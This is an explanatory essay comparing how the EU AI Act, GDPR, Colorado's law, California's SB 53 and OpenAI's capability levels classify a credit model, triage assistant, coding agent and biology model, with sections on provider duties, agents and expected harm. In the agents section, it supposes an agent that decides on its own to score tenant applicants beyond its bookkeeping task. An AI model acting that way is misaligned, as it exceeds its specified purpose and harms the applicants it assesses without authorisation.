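- A credit model estimates whether people will repay a mortgage.
- A hospital uses a general assistant to rank emergency patients by urgency.
- A company sells a coding agent, a program that plans and carries out software work by itself. Its developer rates the underlying frontier model Critical for cybersecurity.
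- A university laboratory releases a small biology model that designs new proteins.

| Definition | Credit model | Triage assistant | Coding agent | Biology model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, listed use | High-risk | High-risk | Not high-risk if sold only for coding | Not high-risk |
| EU AI Act, regulated product | Not high-risk | High-risk if it assesses patients clinically | Not high-risk | Not high-risk |
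| GDPR | Likely high risk | Likely high risk | Depends on the data it handles | Outside the law if it uses no personal data |
| Colorado's 2026 law | Covered if the score influences the decision | Probably exempt | Not covered | Not covered |
| OpenAI's capability levels | No rating | The underlying model may have one | Critical | No rating |
| EU systemic risk | No | The underlying model may have it | Yes, for the model | No |
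| California's SB 53 | Not covered | The underlying model may be covered | Covered | Not covered |

### The reasons for each verdict

The credit model is high-risk in the EU because Annex III lists systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, and the exemptions don't apply because the model profiles applicants. But the European Commission limits this entry to essential services, and its draft guidelines count mortgages, ordinary loans and housing as essential, but not premium credit cards or holiday loans. If the provider could show that it intended the same model only for holiday loans, the model would not be high-risk.

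The exception for detecting fraud is harder to defend. A system whose main purpose is to detect fraud stays off the list even if a lender uses its output to assess credit. It could therefore wrongly flag someone as a fraudster, and lead a lender to refuse them a mortgage, without counting as high-risk.

The triage assistant is high-risk under the EU AI Act, either as a listed use or under Article 6(1). The Commission's examples of listed uses include systems that prioritise patients in emergency departments without making a clinical assessment. If the assistant does make one, it may be a medical device and come under Article 6(1) instead. The underlying model may also have a High or Critical rating, but that rating doesn't measure whether the assistant prioritises patients correctly.

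Annex III doesn't list software development. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, a coding agent instead triggers the AI Act's disclosure duties and, if its code goes into products, the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. The rules on systemic risk apply separately to the model. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must test how the model behaves as part of an agent with tools, and restrict or withhold it if the risk is unacceptable (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). The coding agent may therefore face demanding safety rules without being a high-risk system.

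Suppose the biology model has 3 billion parameters and the laboratory trained it on 500 billion tokens. By the usual estimate, that took:

6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10¹¹) = 9 × 10²¹ operations

This is less than a thousandth of the EU's threshold and less than a ten-thousandth of California's. Lowering the thresholds would not bring the model under either law, because both apply only to general-purpose models and this one does a single kind of task. The European Commission has the power to designate models below the EU threshold, but it could not designate this one for the same reason.

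The biology model could still be dangerous. If it helped an expert design a new toxin that laboratories can't detect, it might create a way to cause mass harm that has no ready precedent, which is roughly what OpenAI means by Critical. But OpenAI's framework covers only OpenAI's models, and the university may not have a framework of its own. Laws against biological weapons apply to anyone who misuses the model, but none of the definitions in the table requires the university laboratory to test it before release.

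### Who is responsible when a hospital changes the purpose

Under Article 25 of the AI Act, an organisation takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A hospital that starts using a general assistant to rank patients seems to have changed the assistant's purpose. Whether it has legally done so depends largely on how the developer described the assistant.

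| How the developer presents the assistant | Provider of the triage system | What the developer owes the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable for almost anything | The developer | A provider's full duties |
| Only for other uses, such as drafting letters | The hospital | Documents, information about known faults, and technical access |
| Only for other uses, with a clear ban on turning it into a high-risk system | The hospital | No help under Article 25(2) |

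If the developer markets the assistant for almost any use, it is high-risk under paragraph 12 of the European Commission's draft guidelines before the hospital buys it. The hospital then remains a deployer, because it didn't make the assistant high-risk.

DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) starts instead from the view that the user of a multi-purpose system defines its intended purpose and may therefore become the provider. This fits poorly with Article 3(12), which defines intended purpose by what the provider specifies. But the firm accepts that paragraph 12 creates a presumption against broadly marketed assistants, and adds that many developers promote their assistants for recruitment and public-sector decisions.

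A hospital that becomes the provider will need the developer's help because it must document a system it didn't build. Under the 2026 amendments (Council of the EU, 2026), this help includes enough documentation to assess compliance, information about how the system can fail, and access for testing.

If the developer has clearly banned high-risk uses, the hospital has a provider's duties but no right to this help, so it probably can't meet the requirements. The exception therefore almost gives the developer a veto over such uses. That is fair to a developer that never wanted its product used on emergency patients, but it also gives other developers a reason to add the same ban to all their documents.

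The hospital could try to rely on Article 25(4), which requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and access the provider needs. Article 25(4) has no exception for suppliers that ban high-risk uses, but a developer could avoid the agreement by refusing to sell. CERRE, a Brussels think tank, warns in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) that real supply chains are often far more complex than the roles in the Act. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

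Responsibility can also shift when a system's purpose stays the same. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity in the European AI Act* (Ferrario, 2026) describes a hospital triage system whose provider retrains it overnight for about a month during a disease outbreak. Meanwhile, the hospital's own engineers make changes the provider doesn't directly oversee. The provider insists it is still the same system, but many clinicians disagree. If the engineers' changes were substantial, the hospital would become the provider, even though the system is still used for triage.

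### Agents that choose their own steps

An agent's purpose is harder to determine because its user gives it a goal and it works out the steps. Suppose a property company uses an agent to match rent payments to tenants, which is bookkeeping and isn't a listed use. Then a manager asks the agent which applicants can afford an empty flat. The agent is now evaluating creditworthiness for housing, which is a listed use, and that single request may have made the company a provider.

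The manager might instead ask the agent to let the flat quickly to someone reliable, and the agent might decide by itself to score the applicants. In that case, neither the agent's developer nor the manager would have specified scoring as a purpose.

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act rests on three unstated assumptions: a system has clear limits when it goes into use, its risks stay fairly stable, and each company has a clear role. Agents don't fit any of these assumptions well. Most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but they aren't necessarily high-risk. A developer also can't foresee every risk that will arise once customers connect an agent to their own tools.

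Paragraph 12 helps if the developer sold the agent for general use, but not much if the developer consistently sold it for bookkeeping alone.

DLA Piper reads the draft guidelines on employment as judging a system by its effect on people where it is used, not by its stated purpose. That test would suit AI agents better, but the same draft calls intended purpose "the only relevant determinant" of whether a system is on the list.

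*AI Agents Under EU Law* recommends that providers start by listing an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. This seems the most workable approach, because a provider can limit an agent's access even when it can't predict the agent's plans. If the bookkeeping agent can't open applicants' files, it can't use them to score anyone, however the manager words the request. This technical limit would also be better evidence of the agent's intended purpose than a statement in a manual.

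The same paper concludes that high-risk agents can't currently meet the Act's requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. If that is right, the property company couldn't solve its problem just by completing a provider's paperwork.

### Identical software with two manuals

Suppose a company sells the same program under two names. The program uses a patient's record to estimate how much care the patient will need. In one manual, the company instructs hospitals to use the estimates to rank emergency patients, and in the other, to plan rooms and beds. The triage version is high-risk. The bed-planning version probably isn't, because the European Commission's examples of unlisted uses include a very similar system that estimates healing times for bed management.

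The labels match the harm as long as hospitals use each version as its manual instructs. Suppose 100 hospitals buy each version, each hospital has 50,000 emergency patients a year, and the program badly underestimates 1% of them. The triage version could push 50,000 patients a year too far down the queue, while the same errors in the bed-planning version would mostly leave wards short of beds. But if ten of the bed-planning hospitals quietly used their version to rank patients, it would rank 5,000 people a year too low, and its maker might never have tested it for that use.

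Under the test Ferrario proposes, two systems are the same only if they have the same intended function, have to meet the same requirements for working properly, and meet them to the same degree. The two versions have different functions, so they are different systems even though their code is identical. Ferrario argues that the AI Act has no such test for stand-alone high-risk systems, and he recommends that providers state the intended purpose more precisely and in a form that others can test.

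His test works well for deciding which rules apply, but it could mislead a company deciding whom to warn about a fault. If the triage version underrates the urgency of heart attacks in women, the bed-planning version has the same flaw, and the hospitals using it need to know.

### One rare disaster and many small injustices

Suppose the biology model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of contributing to an outbreak that kills 10,000 people. That is one expected death a year. The credit model wrongly refuses 1,000 mortgages a year. If 1,000 wrongful refusals are as bad as one death, the two models have the same expected harm.

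The EU classifies the credit model as high-risk but gives the biology model no specific classification. The biology model falls outside SB 53 and the EU's rules on systemic risk because it is small and specialised. Both would cover a frontier model with the same chance of causing an outbreak, so the difference in classification doesn't show that lawmakers care less about rare disasters.

Even with equal expected harm, the two models need different rules. The credit model makes about 1,000 errors every year, so an auditor can count them, and an applicant can appeal and perhaps still get a mortgage. The biology model has a 99.7% chance of running for 30 years without an outbreak, so a regulator could learn almost nothing from its record, and an appeal could not help people who had died. Testing the model and controlling who can use it would have to come before any outbreak.

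A good rule for dividing a regulator's budget between the two models is to spend the money wherever it prevents the most expected harm, whatever the kind. But the same safeguards may not work for both models.

Adding up small injustices can also hide how they are distributed among people. Suppose ten lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of good applicants. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that all ten refuse a given good applicant is 1 in 10 billion. If all ten use the same credit model and follow its score, the chance is 1 in 10. The average number of wrongful refusals is the same in both cases, but with a shared model a tenth of good applicants can't get a mortgage from any of the ten lenders.

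### Three inferences that fail

People often move from one meaning of "high risk" to another without noticing. The coding agent is not necessarily safe just because it is not high-risk under the AI Act. "Not high-risk" there means that the agent has no listed use and isn't a regulated product or a safety component of one, while "safe" means that little risk remains after safeguards. The agent can lack the label and still be able to break into well-defended computers. Uuk reports that the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, warned that incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face are likely to recur. The ability to hack did not by itself make the models in that attack high-risk systems under the Act.

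The argument "It is high-risk, so it should be stopped" contains the opposite mistake. In the premise, "high-risk" refers to a class of uses that the EU allows under certain conditions, but the conclusion follows only if the risk is too great to accept. If the credit model wrongly refuses 2% of good applicants and the loan officers it replaced wrongly refused 4%, banning the model and returning to loan officers would double the wrongful refusals.

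This inference is more reasonable under some other definitions. If a hospital does a data protection assessment and finds a high risk it can't reduce, it must consult the regulator, who can ban the planned use. If a system is rated Critical, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. And if someone has good grounds to think a project has a 10% chance of killing everyone, that is a strong reason to stop it.

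The AI Act's high-risk rules apply to the triage assistant because of what the hospital uses it for, even if the model's developer calls the risk low. A rating like Anthropic's "low" refers to the risk of catastrophe, and a model that is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe can still put a patient in the wrong place in a queue.

### One vocabulary or several

A common vocabulary would make these mistakes less likely and help companies that sell in several places. OpenAI has asked governments for common frameworks for frontier models, and governments already share some terms. For example, New York uses California's definition of catastrophic risk.

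The most ambitious version would be a single scale from 1 to 5 for every AI system. The score would hide a contested judgement about how to weigh refused mortgages against deaths, and it would be a poor guide to what anyone should do. If both models scored 4, a rule for level 4 might require the biology laboratory to offer appeals to rejected applicants, even though it has no applicants, or require the bank to screen mortgage applicants for links to weapons programmes.

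A more modest approach is to standardise how systems are described but still judge their risk separately under each law. *AI Agents Under EU Law* mentions a proposal by the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, to describe agents by their autonomy, adaptiveness, field of use and scale of impact. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act include a similar scheme for the bodies that inspect high-risk systems. The Council of the EU text has separate codes for the applicable product law, the type of biometric system and the underlying technology. An inspection body can combine these codes without giving the system an overall grade.

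Separate terms do require the hospital to learn what "high-risk", "high risk" and "High" mean in three different documents, and small organisations may get this wrong. But a single label would not remove the difficulty, because the hospital would still have to find out which duties came with it.

Merging two terms makes sense when they serve the same purpose. The White House could replace "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI with a single category because agencies had to take much the same precautions for both. OpenAI and Meta both use "critical" when deciding whether to develop or release a model, but they mean different things by it, so a shared definition would help their customers. The EU's list and OpenAI's capability levels serve different purposes and should keep different names. "Listed use" would be a better name for most of the EU's category, since few people would assume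 from that name that an unlisted system must be safe or that a listed one should be banned.
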